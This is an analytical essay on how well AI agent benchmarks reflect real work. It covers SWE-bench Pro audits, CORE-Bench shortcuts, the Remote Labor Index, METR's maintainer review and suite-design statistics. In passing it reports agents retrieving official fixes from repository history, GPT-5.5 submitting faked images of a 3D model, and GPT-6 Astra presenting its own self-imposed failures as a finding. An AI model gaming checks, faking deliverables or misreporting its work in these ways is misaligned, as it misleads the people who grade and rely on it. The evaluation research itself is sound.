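OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on SWE-bench Pro's public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Part of the rise probably comes from how people ran the test. The 23.3% was GPT-5's score at medium reasoning effort, with limits of 50 turns and $2 per task. At high effort, GPT-5 scored 25.9% under the same limits but 41.8% in Deng and colleagues' main results. Scale AI's leaderboard now allows 250 turns and has no cost limit.

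Scores also vary with the scaffold. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), gives GPT-5.4 a score of 50.5% with a plain command-line scaffold and 54.7% with OpenAI's own, while OpenAI had reported 57.7%. CAIS also found that agents could look up the official fix in a repository's history or download the corrected code, so it blocked both routes. Differences in setup can be as large as the gap between public and commercial code for Claude Opus 4.1, but they are too small to explain the whole rise, which is still more than 38 points when measured from 41.8%.

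OpenAI then audited the public set. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken (27.4% of the set). Software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). Some tests rejected correct work, others accepted incomplete work, and some task descriptions left out requirements or pointed to the wrong behaviour. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

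The audit implies that the best model passed some broken tasks. Its score of 80.3% means about 587 solved tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. If 249 are broken, it must have passed at least 105. Loose tests explain some of these passes, but they were the main fault in only 30 tasks (4.1% of the set) according to the first review and 69 (9.4%) according to the engineers. If those labels are right, the model passed at least 26 tasks (first review) or 36 (engineers) that had overly strict tests or a deficient description. It may have worked out the missing requirement from the surrounding code, remembered the real fix or found a copy of it. The effects of faulty tests and familiarity are therefore hard to separate, because a model that knows the fix can pass a test that a good engineer would fail.

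Another way to limit memorisation is to keep collecting new tasks. SWE-rebench, which supplied the recent bugs in the experiment with disguised repositories, does this automatically from GitHub. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) notes that it also lets researchers test on repositories that they did not train on. SWE-bench-Live also keeps adding recent issues. A model can't have memorised a fix written after its training, but these suites still take their descriptions and tests from public projects, so they can have the same faults as SWE-bench Verified. Scores from different months are also hard to compare, since the tasks may have become harder or easier.

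Writing the tasks from scratch avoids more of these problems. DeepSWE's developers wrote 113 tasks for 91 repositories and kept the solutions out of the public code. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that GPT-5.5 solved 70% of them and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 58%, although the solutions were about 5.5 times as long as those in SWE-bench Pro. This is good evidence that strong coding results don't depend on having seen the fixes, though the models may still have known the repositories. Spreading the tasks across many repositories also makes the results more precise. If results within a repository are correlated at ρ = 0.1, DeepSWE's 113 tasks have an effective sample size of about 110, compared with about 97 for the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro.

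### Hidden games in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 changes the environment in a different way. Its tasks are small interactive games without instructions, so an agent has to explore each one to find out what its actions do and what the goal is. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, keeps the games used for official scoring hidden. At the launch in March 2026, it reported that people could solve every game, while leading AI models scored under 1%. Because people could solve the games, broken games could not have caused the models' failures.

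By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. Such a rise on hidden games is much better evidence of general improvement than the same rise on public tasks, because developers can't collect the solutions in advance. However, it only supports claims about new games of this kind. Developers can still practise on public examples or build similar games for training, and an agent that has learned how such games usually work may not do as well in unfamiliar office software.

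The 30-point difference between the two results comes from the setup, not the games. The standard setup is better for comparing models from different companies. The adapted setup better shows what this model can do with suitable support, but its score doesn't show whether the same adaptations help elsewhere.

### Other fields in CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce published research. The agent receives a paper's code and data, and must get the code running and answer questions about the results. The hardest version, CORE-Bench Hard, has 45 tasks from computer science, medicine and the social sciences, and gives the agent no instructions beyond the code's README file. After an agent had scored close to the maximum, *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examined logs of the best agents' work to see what those scores meant.

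They found faults in 31 of the 45 tasks. Fifteen had errors: in seven, valid answers were graded as wrong, four were impossible, three had unclear questions, and one had a wrong answer key. Twenty tasks, including four of those fifteen, allowed a shortcut. In one, the answer was the label of a blue line in a plot, which an agent could guess from the order in which the plotting software assigns colours. In another, it was a number that an agent could get by counting rows in a data file, without reproducing anything. These faults had gone unnoticed because weaker agents usually got stuck installing software, before they could exploit a shortcut or give a correct answer that the grader rejected.

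Nadgir and colleagues removed 16 tasks, repaired 15 and added 10 built the same way as the originals. Scores remained high on the resulting 39-task benchmark, CORE-Bench v1.1. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 with a scaffold called CORE-Agent, solved every task. Shortcuts therefore were not the main reason for the original high scores. The scaffold mattered a lot, though. GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of the tasks with OpenAI's Codex scaffold but 51.3% with CORE-Agent.

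The researchers also assembled 19 tasks to test whether the skill carried over to other fields. Ten are from engineering, five from physics and two from economics. The other two are from computer science, which the original suite already covered, so only 17 come from new fields. Twelve agents, all using Codex, attempted both sets. The table lists the eight that used default settings.

| Model and reasoning effort | CORE-Bench v1.1 (39 tasks) | Other fields (19 tasks) |
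|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, medium | 84.6% | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.1, medium | 87.2% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5.2, medium | 94.9% | 100% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, medium | 97.4% | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.4, low | 92.3% | 84.2% |
| GPT-5.4, medium | 94.9% | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.4, high | 97.4% | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 97.4% | 100% |

The other four agents were versions of GPT-5.4 with different limits on helper agents. They scored 92.3% to 97.4% on v1.1 and 84.2% to 94.7% on the other fields. Across all twelve agents, the average fell from 94.0% to 90.8%. Four agents did better on the new tasks and eight did worse.

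Nineteen tasks are too few to support Nadgir and colleagues' conclusion that near-maximum accuracy carries over to other fields. Each task changes the score by more than 5 percentage points. The 95% interval for a perfect score runs from 83.2% to 100%, and the interval for 16 tasks out of 19 runs from 62.4% to 94.5%. An agent that solves 90% of such tasks in the long run would get all 19 right about one time in seven. If an agent's true success rate fell from 95% on the old fields to 80% on the new ones, an ordinary significance test on sets of these sizes would miss the fall about two times in three.

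Their own test for whether the top agents differ allows an even wider margin. It replaces the number of tasks with its square root to allow for related tasks, so the 19 tasks count as about four. Two agents' scores would have to differ by almost 29 points for the test to distinguish them. Testing twelve agents doesn't help much, since all of them attempted the same 19 tasks with the same scaffold.

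The way the researchers chose the tasks may also have raised the scores. They began with 30 tasks and had 24 after a first round of removals, repairs and additions. They then examined tasks that the Codex agents had failed, and removed five more because of errors. Removing them could raise scores but not lower them. The results do rule out a collapse, because an agent whose success rate had dropped to 50% would have almost no chance of solving 16 or more of the 19 remaining tasks, and every agent solved at least that many.

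### How repeated testing wears out a hidden set

A hidden set can lose its value even if nobody sees the tasks, because developers can use the scores to choose between systems. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a system on 500 hidden tasks, and all 20 have a true success rate of 80%. Each score will have a standard error of 1.8 points, and the highest of the 20 will on average be about 3.3 points too high. With 80 hidden tasks, it will be about 8 points too high. These figures assume the versions' results are independent. Similar versions tend to fail the same tasks, which reduces the effect, but a developer who builds 20 more versions from the winner and tests again can increase it.

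The ImageNet results suggest that overfitting to a reused test set can be slow. Recht and colleagues offer two possible reasons: people used the test in a restricted way, and the models they could choose from were fairly similar. The size of the original ImageNet test probably helped too, because 50,000 photographs leave much less random error to exploit than a few dozen agent tasks.

Held-out tasks may lose their usefulness faster in other ways. To test commercial models on GSM1k, Zhang and colleagues had to send the problems to the companies' servers. They thought the companies were unlikely to train on the problems, but held back some extra ones in case that happened. If the hidden tasks are built the same way as the public ones, tuning an agent to the public tasks may raise its scores on both without improving its performance on other work.

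A hidden set can reveal tuning to the public tasks if its makers compare scores on the two sets early on. Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* for a teamwork benchmark with 160 public tasks and 80 hidden ones. Across the 18 models tested at default effort, the average difference at release was almost exactly zero, so a consistent advantage on the public tasks among later models would suggest tuning. A single model's advantage would have to be large to suggest the same, because the differences at release already ranged from 6 points in favour of the public tasks to 6 points in favour of the hidden ones, and the margin of error for one model is roughly 7 to 10 points.

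SWE-bench Pro's 858 hidden tasks will be harder to use this way. They come from different repositories than the public tasks, and Deng and colleagues published no scores on them at release. A later model could do worse on the hidden tasks because those repositories are harder. Running some of the 2025 models on both sets would provide the missing comparison, but it would use the hidden set once.

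## How far benchmark results carry over to real use

Testing a system on new tasks can show whether its score holds for similar tasks, but a claim that the system is useful needs evidence from outside the benchmark, such as a client accepting its work or a software project adopting its code. Systems often do worse by these standards than their benchmark scores suggest, and it is hard to tell why. Real work may be more varied than the benchmark, but it may also be harder, be judged more strictly, come with vaguer instructions or depend on other people.

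### Patches that pass the tests but fail review

SWE-bench Verified relies on automated tests, but the maintainers who decide what goes into a project's code also care whether a fix is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves other features working. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares the two standards. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.)

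METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 patches written for 95 of the suite's tasks by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Of these, 265 had passed the automated tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, without knowing which patches came from people.

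The reviewers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, even though the projects had adopted all of them at the time. To allow for this inconsistency, METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. After this adjustment, the acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automated pass rate, and about half of the passing patches would not have made it into the project. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 percentage points.

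The adjustment depends heavily on those 47 fixes. With so few, the true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the gap at about 18 to 30 points. METR's standard error of 2.7 points does not include this uncertainty. METR also treats the patches as independent, although several address the same bug and one person reviewed all the patches for Sphinx.

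This gap comes from the grading and not from task variety, because METR applied both standards to the same tasks. Some rejected patches had poor style, but others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the reported problem, so the tests had missed real errors too. The lack of feedback may also contribute, since the agents had one attempt, while a human contributor would normally revise a patch after a reviewer's comments. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems.

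Over-strict tests have the opposite effect. OpenAI points out that open-source bug reports and fixes often result from long discussions, so the tests don't always match the report. METR found a wrongly rejected patch for only one of 27 issues, but the true share could be as high as 19%, so this result doesn't contradict OpenAI's finding of faults in at least 16% of the suite.

METR's sample is fairly homogeneous, covering only three of the suite's repositories and leaving out Django, the largest. The gap appeared in all three repositories, at 18.3 points in scikit-learn and 23.3 in Sphinx, but it could be larger or smaller in projects with different review habits.

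### Freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested agents on a much wider range of work. The index has 240 projects in 23 categories, including animation, architecture, product design, audio production and data analysis. Most come from professionals on the freelance platform Upwork, who sold the researchers samples of their past work. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. All but ten projects are private.

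Three people judge each piece of AI work. They read the brief, look through the files and compare the AI's work with the professional's, usually in about 11 minutes. Each then decides whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work and whether it meets the brief at least as well as the professional's. The majority decides, and the *automation rate* is the share of projects that pass.

Mazeika and colleagues report that judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence of reliable judging because almost all the work failed. Two judges who each accepted a random 3% of the work would also agree about 94% of the time. Agreement will be a better test of the judging method now that agents succeed more often.

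In October 2025, the best of six agents, Manus, completed six of the freelance projects (2.5%). The worst, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed two (0.8%), so the order of the agents was mostly chance. The gap between these results and coding benchmark scores was much clearer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 passed the tests on 66% and 64% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks in METR's sample, but completed only 2.1% and 1.7% of the freelance projects.

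Task variety probably accounts for part of this contrast. Earlier agent benchmarks concentrated on software, research and writing, while much of the index is visual and audio work that requires specialised software. The agents' few successes were mainly in audio, images, writing and code for data visualisations. But the index also differs from SWE-bench Verified in difficulty and grading. Its projects take far longer, and its judges assess the finished product as a client would. They found poor quality in 45.6% of the AI's work, missing or incomplete parts in 35.7% and corrupted or unusable files in 17.6%. Some work had more than one of these problems.

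Vague instructions and work with people are less likely explanations, because the researchers checked that each brief contained enough information and excluded projects that required contact with a client or a team. Variety, difficulty and grading remain possible explanations, and the index can't separate their effects. To isolate variety, a study would need projects of equal length and difficulty, graded by the same judges, with some in fields that popular benchmarks cover and some in fields they don't.

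In programming, tasks that take people longer tend to be harder for AI. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on an update to the index, says that this pattern did not hold across the index's mix of projects. The kind of work may matter more than its length, though different kinds of work also differ in software, file formats and quality standards.

The index isn't a random sample of freelance work either. Mazeika and colleagues started with Upwork's 64 categories and ruled out 21, including work that requires physical labour, work whose results take time to appear, and work that judges can't easily assess on a web page. Excluding back-end programming under the last rule may make agents look worse, while leaving out client contact may make them look better. Other benchmarks of paid work have similar problems. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* describes APEX-Agents,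 a set of tasks for bankers, consultants and lawyers. Its builders used language models to make the tasks harder, and it is unclear how different from ordinary work this made them.

### The rise to 41.3%

Scores on the index have since risen quickly. In mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that the newest models completed substantially more projects than their predecessors. The best, Claude Fable 5, reached 16.1%. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for the model of that name, or about 99 of the 240 projects.

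Part of the rise to Fable 5's score of 16.1% came from a better setup. According to 新智元, the newer agents had up to 24 hours per project, a powerful graphics processor and a second agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project, and the other models $50. It attempted 218 of the 240 projects, but counting the other 22 as failures would lower its score only to 14.6%. More than half of the total rise came later, between Fable 5.1 (17.9%) and Fable 5.2.

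High benchmark scores in 2025 were therefore a poor guide to how much freelance work agents could do then. But as models improved on other benchmarks, they also began to complete far more of these projects, so benchmark progress did have some bearing on real work.

The sudden rise may partly reflect the all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose a client accepts a project only if the agent meets all ten requirements, and success on each requirement is independent of the others. An agent that meets each requirement 80% of the time would complete 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of such projects. At 95% per requirement, it would complete about 60%. A moderate gain on a benchmark of short tasks could therefore accompany a very large gain on whole projects, even if both draw on the same skills.

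*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) shows the same difference between partial and complete success. Epoch AI, a research organisation, gave models five categories of its own work, such as graphic design and planning research, and judged the results by the standards it applies to staff. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected any of the work, or sent it back for revision, if a human employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

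No task passed, partly because the researchers had removed a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do in one try and that Epoch now partly automates. Models also did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones, so the shortfall may come from difficulty, vague instructions or strict grading as well as from unfamiliar kinds of work. One workplace and five categories are too few to separate these causes.

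*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a later test that included stronger models. None of the six models tested met the employee standard, so even the two at the top of Epoch's combined index of benchmark results could not do this work without supervision.

### When people work with AI

Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* says that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for part of a task rather than to automate all of it. They care whether it saves time or improves the result, and a solve rate doesn't measure either.

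METR tested how AI tools from early 2025 performed in real use by running a randomised trial. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they already knew well, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed, although they had expected it to save time and still believed afterwards that it had. The leading models at the time could solve 40% to 52% of the tasks in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark on their own.

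A model that solves half the tasks in a benchmark can still slow people down. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand, requesting and checking an AI solution takes 20 minutes, and unusable solutions are redone by hand. If half the solutions are usable, the average task takes 20 + 0.5 × 60 = 50 minutes, which is 10 minutes faster than working by hand. If stricter standards leave only a quarter usable, it takes 20 + 0.75 × 60 = 65 minutes, which is 5 minutes slower. METR suggests that the gap between automated tests and maintainers' judgments makes the slowdown slightly less surprising.

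The trial can't show whether homogeneity in coding benchmarks contributed, because the developers' tasks differed from benchmark tasks in size and standards as well as variety, and the developers' knowledge of the code left less for AI to help with. The trial also had only sixteen developers, and the tools were far weaker than current ones, so the 19% figure is poor evidence about AI assistance today.

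*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) discusses 28 cases from education, healthcare, software and law in which good test results did not lead to useful systems. One is a widely used hospital model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It had done well in its developer's internal tests, but in use it missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of patients.

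Mondal and Bhardwaj divide the causes of these failures into measures that don't capture the real goal, short-term success that doesn't last, and averages that hide failures for particular groups or settings. The last is closest to the problem of homogeneous tests. Their collection includes only failures, so it can't be used to estimate how often benchmarks mislead. Many of the cases are also old, and some, including the sepsis model, don't involve generative AI.

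### Which model is better and how good it is

A benchmark's scores can be inaccurate predictions of every model's performance in real use and still put the models in the right order. The scores carry over if a model that solves 80% of the suite also succeeds at about 80% of the real work, while the ranking carries over if the best model on the suite is also the best at the work. A company choosing between two models mainly needs the ranking, but the score matters when the company decides whether anyone must check the model's output.

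The Remote Labor Index's developers tried replacing its human judges with AI ones. According to 新智元, the AI judges ranked the models in roughly the right order but overstated Claude Opus 4.8's automation rate by a factor of about 2.5 and GPT-5.5's by a factor of nearly three. In one case, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of a 3D model, and a judge could discover this only by opening the 3D model itself.

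Anthropic published results for four models on the index and nine other benchmarks. The table shows some of them.

| Benchmark | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 41.3% | 21.3% | 20.8% | 17.9% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (coding) | 49.1% | 45.5% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 51.4% | 42.5% | 41.4% | 31.4% |
| OSWorld 2.1 (computer use) | 89.3% | 87.2% | 79.5% | 83.5% |
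| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 74.2% | 67.7% | 57.2% | 65.6% |

Fable 5.2 had the highest percentage of the four models on all nine other benchmarks, so choosing by any of them would have led to the best model for the freelance projects. The other three ranked in different orders on different benchmarks, but their scores on the index are so close that their order there may be due to chance. The size of Fable 5.2's lead didn't carry over. It was only 2 points ahead of Opus 5.5 on OSWorld but completed almost twice as many freelance projects.

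Four models are weak evidence for a general rule, especially when three come from the company that chose the benchmarks. Rankings also don't always carry over to real use. METR's maintainers found GPT-5's code substantially worse in quality than that of Anthropic's models, although about as many of its patches passed (61) as Claude Opus 4's (60) and Claude Sonnet 4.5's (63). JetBrains' *The Benchmark Meaning Gap*, which describes the earlier experiments with Django tasks, reports that one open model, Qwen3-32B, scored higher on SWE-bench than another, Qwen-2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, but lower at finishing half-written Django methods.

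### Hardt's case for benchmarks

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt has studied why benchmarks have been useful despite such faults. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and considers them broken but fixable.

His case relies on rankings. As with the rebuilt ImageNet, the better classifiers usually stay ahead even when every score falls. ImageNet rankings also carry over to other collections of images. Researchers could therefore use the benchmark to find better methods, even though its scores poorly predicted accuracy elsewhere. In 2012, for example, an eight-layer neural network beat its rivals on ImageNet by a wide margin and set off the rapid growth of deep learning.

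Language models made it harder to judge how far benchmark results carry over to real use, because developers train them on different and often secret data. One model may beat another on a benchmark only because it was trained more on that kind of question. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried to remove this advantage by training every model on the same examples of that kind of question before testing it.

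They used 61 open models from six families and 24 benchmarks, each with at least 1,000 training examples. For each combination of model and benchmark, they:

1. trained the model on the benchmark's own training examples, in three versions that learned at different speeds;
2. kept the version that did best on a separate set of examples;
3. scored it on the benchmark's test questions.

The researchers ranked the 1,464 trained models on each benchmark and compared the rankings with those of the untrained models. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

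Without the extra training, the average τ was 0.52, meaning that two benchmarks agreed on the order of about 76% of model pairs on average. With the training, the average τ rose to 0.76, or about 88% of model pairs, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Even benchmarks for the same skill often disagreed without the training. For the two mathematics benchmarks, τ was 0.55 without it and 0.84 with it.

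The extra training might have created this agreement rather than revealed it, so the researchers also measured how well the original models predicted new text from Wikipedia, a question-and-answer site and scientific papers. Among models without instruction training, those that predicted text better before the extra training generally scored higher on the benchmarks after it (average τ of 0.78). This is good evidence that the rankings reflect differences that existed before the extra training. The relation was weaker for instruction-trained models (0.51).

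These results support the view that uneven practice causes much of the disagreement between benchmarks. They are most useful to someone who plans to train a model for a particular job, because the study compares what models can achieve after training. The method deliberately removes differences in earlier practice, which still affect people who use a chatbot without training it further. The method is also hard to apply to commercial models whose developers don't let outsiders train them.

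The agreement may be weaker among leading models. The models in the study ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and almost any sensible test would rank most of the large ones above most of the small ones. A single factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores after training, and it rose with the computing power used to build each model. People choosing between two frontier models are usually comparing much more similar systems.

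The benchmarks also resemble one another. Twenty-two of the 24 score a model by the probabilities it assigns to given answers, and most are multiple-choice. Benchmarks with a common format can agree because skill with that format raises scores on all of them. The researchers left out six other benchmarks because of problems during training, such as a lack of improvement in over a fifth of the models. Leaving these out may have raised the agreement among the rest.

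Zhang and colleagues argue that a ranking from one benchmark is likely to hold for a practitioner's own work too. They don't test this, because they only use outcomes from benchmarks. It would be much stronger evidence if the rankings agreed with whether clients or maintainers accept a model's work, because they can reject work for reasons that no benchmark in the set measures. To test this directly, researchers could have clients or maintainers judge work from many models, then check whether rankings from before or after the extra training better predicted which models' work they accepted.

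## Building and reporting a more varied suite

The designer of a suite needs to decide what its scores are for before writing any tasks. *ECBD* (Liu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) adapts a method from educational testing that starts with the intended use, meaning which systems will take the test, who will read the results and what those readers will do with them. The designer then defines the ability to measure, collects a pool of possible tasks and chooses among them. At each step, the designer describes the choice, gives a reason for it and looks for evidence that the reason holds. Liu and colleagues warn that without a clear purpose, designers are likely to choose whatever is convenient or customary.

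### A sampling grid for a customer-service agent

Suppose an airline wants to know how many of its customers' written requests an agent could handle alone. The target population might be all the written requests from the past year. The designer lists features that vary among them and could affect success, such as the type of request, the booking system (the airline has a new one and an old one) and the length of the solution (short if it takes up to five actions, otherwise long). A random sample of real requests then shows how common each combination is. In this invented example, the shares are:

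| Request | Booking system | Short solution | Long solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | new | 30% | 6% |
| Refund | old | 8% | 6% |
| Flight change | new | 14% | 8% |
| Flight change | old | 4% | 4% |
| Complaint | new | 6% | 6% |
| Complaint | old | 2% | 6% |

For each of the 12 cells, the designer draws real requests at random and turns each into a template. Random drawing matters here too, because a designer who picks by hand will tend to pick tidy requests.

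With 60 templates and ten tasks from each, the designer could give every cell five templates or divide them in proportion to each cell's share of real requests. Suppose an agent solves 90% of short tasks and 50% of long ones. With five templates per cell, half the tasks are long, so the plain average is 70%. But only 36% of real requests are long, so the agent would succeed on about 76% of all real requests. Weighting each cell's result by its share corrects the average.

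Equal division makes the overall score less precise. If results within a template have a correlation (ρ) of 0.2, the 95% margin is 6.0 points with equal division and about 5.1 with proportional division. But proportional division leaves only one template for short complaints in the old system, too few to learn anything about that cell. Even five templates give only a rough answer, with a margin of 14 points around a cell's score of 90%. Results for larger groups, such as all the long tasks, are more useful.

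In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) repeatedly drew 40 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, giving each eligible repository the same chance of selection regardless of its size. Without weights, the average score was 3 to 4 points below the full suite's. Weighting the tasks to match the suite's mix of difficulty removed most of this bias and made scores vary less between draws.

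A grid grows quickly as features are added. Four features with three values each already make 81 combinations. Nine well-chosen combinations are enough to include every pair of values, but they can miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions coincide. The results also support claims only about the conditions the grid covers. Testing an agent on two booking systems is enough if the airline has only those two, but adding more templates for them won't show how the agent would do at another company.

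### Dividing the budget

The best number of tasks per template depends on what templates cost. Let a new instance cost 1 unit and a new template cost *c*, and suppose the designer makes *T* templates with *m* instances each. The budget is then *B* = *T*(*c* + *m*). The variance of the average score is the variance for independent tasks multiplied by the design effect:

variance = σ²[1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]/(*Tm*).

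Replacing *T* with *B*/(*c* + *m*) and multiplying out gives

variance = (σ²/*B*) × [*c*(1 − ρ)/*m* + *m*ρ + *c*ρ + 1 − ρ].

Only the first two terms in the bracket depend on *m*. The first shrinks as *m* grows, because the cost of each template is spread over more tasks. The second grows, because more of the budget goes to tasks that repeat one another. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

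*m* = √(*c*(1 − ρ)/ρ).

If a template costs 25 times as much as an instance and ρ is 0.2, the best number of instances per template is √(25 × 0.8/0.2) = 10. The table shows what a budget of 3,500 units would buy.

| Instances per template | Templates | Tasks | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 134 | 134 | 134 |
| 5 | 116 | 580 | 322 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 357 |
| 20 | 77 | 1,540 | 321 |
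| 50 | 46 | 2,300 | 213 |
| 100 | 28 | 2,800 | 135 |

Halving or doubling the best number of instances per template reduces the effective sample size by only about 10%, so a rough estimate of ρ is enough. When in doubt, using more templates with fewer instances each is safer, because clustered standard errors are unreliable with few clusters.

Medical researchers use the same formula to plan trials. *Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency* gives an example in which each patient costs 60 and each measurement 10. The formula gives 3.74 measurements per patient. By direct calculation, the cheapest adequate trial takes four measurements per patient and costs 8,400. With three measurements per patient it would cost 8,640, and with one it would cost 12,180.

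Measured correlations differ enough between benchmarks to change how many items to include per template or repository. Qiu estimated ρ at about 0.74 for GSM-Symbolic templates, using one small maths model, and at about 0.04 for SWE-bench Verified repositories. At *c* = 25, the formula gives about three instances per maths template but about 25 tasks per repository. For repositories, *c* is probably higher because of the setup involved, which would raise the number of tasks further. The high correlation within templates makes scores much more variable when problems share templates. Over repeated draws of 100 maths problems, scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates. With the ten-template design, two equally good models could easily score 10 points apart.

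A designer can estimate ρ from earlier results on the same suite or from a small trial. For SWE-bench Verified, Qiu used results from just three earlier systems to predict how much concentrating tasks in two repositories would increase the spread of scores, with a median error of 1%. But the prediction was for a typical system, and ρ varied considerably between systems.

Repeated runs draw on the same budget as new tasks. On MMLU, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributes about 80% of the variance to differences between questions, and reports that choosing the mix of questions, wordings and repeats more carefully roughly halved the error. Some repetition can still be worthwhile because it shows how much a system's answers vary. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) divides a fixed number of outputs between tasks and repeats,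 using disagreements between runs to limit the estimated error. With 1,100 outputs for each model configuration on a coding benchmark, this method gave narrower intervals than uniform random sampling in 15 of 16 cases, with a median reduction of 30.6%.

### Finding gaps and duplicates

Before writing new tasks, a designer can check what existing suites cover. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool for this. The user describes a use case in ordinary words, and a language model writes a few example questions for it. The tool then retrieves the most similar items from about 70,000 in more than 20 suites, and another language model filters out irrelevant ones.

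To look for gaps, Diddee and colleagues changed one detail of a request at a time and measured the share of retrieved items that were clearly relevant. For requests to write a function, the share was 87% in Python, 74% in C++, 29% in Java and 10% in Go. A high score on "coding" may therefore be weak evidence of ability in Go. The measure is better at finding scarcity than at comparing amounts, because the tool returns a limited number of items. A language with fifty good items could get the same share as one with five thousand.

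Diddee and colleagues found that items on the same topic can rank models differently. Among eight models, some of the best on multiple-choice questions about Hinduism came nearly last on retrieved items that asked them to complete a passage on the subject. They attribute such reversals to different formats or scoring rules, different definitions of the skill, and a shift from recalling a fact to applying it. A designer who fills a gap with items chosen only by topic may therefore not measure the intended skill.

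The opposite problem is duplication that nobody can see in the wording. Wu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild*, compared 88 benchmarks in three ways, using 32 language models:

- They measured how similar the questions were in meaning. Most pairs of benchmarks fell in a narrow range, whether or not they covered the same subject.
- They checked whether the same models did well on both benchmarks. Scores agreed almost everywhere, and agreement depended more on the benchmark's family and format than on its subject. The history questions in MMLU agreed more closely with MMLU's chemistry questions than with another history benchmark.
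- They found words in ordinary text whose predictability to a model was related to its benchmark score, and called each set of words a *signature*. They then compared how predictable the models found two benchmarks' signatures. The average correlation was 0.285 for benchmarks meant to test the same kind of ability and 0.087 for the rest. Mathematics and logic had a correlation of 0.21, while coding was the most distinct.

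Questions about history and chemistry both require a model to read carefully, follow instructions and choose among options. If models differ mainly in those skills, the two sets of questions will measure much the same thing. Agent tasks with different stories can overlap in a similar way when they require the same sequence of tools.

None of the three measures can establish whether two benchmarks are duplicates. Scores can agree simply because stronger models do better at everything. Signatures are meant to avoid this, but choosing a few words from an enormous collection to fit 32 models makes chance matches likely. Wu and colleagues used the signatures to predict the score of a model left out of the final calculation, with an average error of 0.075, compared with 0.180 for guessing the mean. If that model had already helped to select the words, as their description suggests, the check was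 too easy. Random error in the signatures would also lower the correlations between them, so a low correlation is weak evidence that two benchmarks test different abilities.

*Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 ways of choosing a smaller set of tasks from an existing suite. The comparison covered ten agent benchmarks, using published results from 12 to 101 agents on each. One method, Category Partition, works much like the sampling grid. It groups tasks by features such as repository, length and whether the description includes an error trace, then takes one task from each group in turn. It divided SWE-bench Verified into 89 groups, of which the five largest held 35.4% of the tasks and 30 had only one task each. A designer could use a list of these groups and their sizes to decide where to add tasks.

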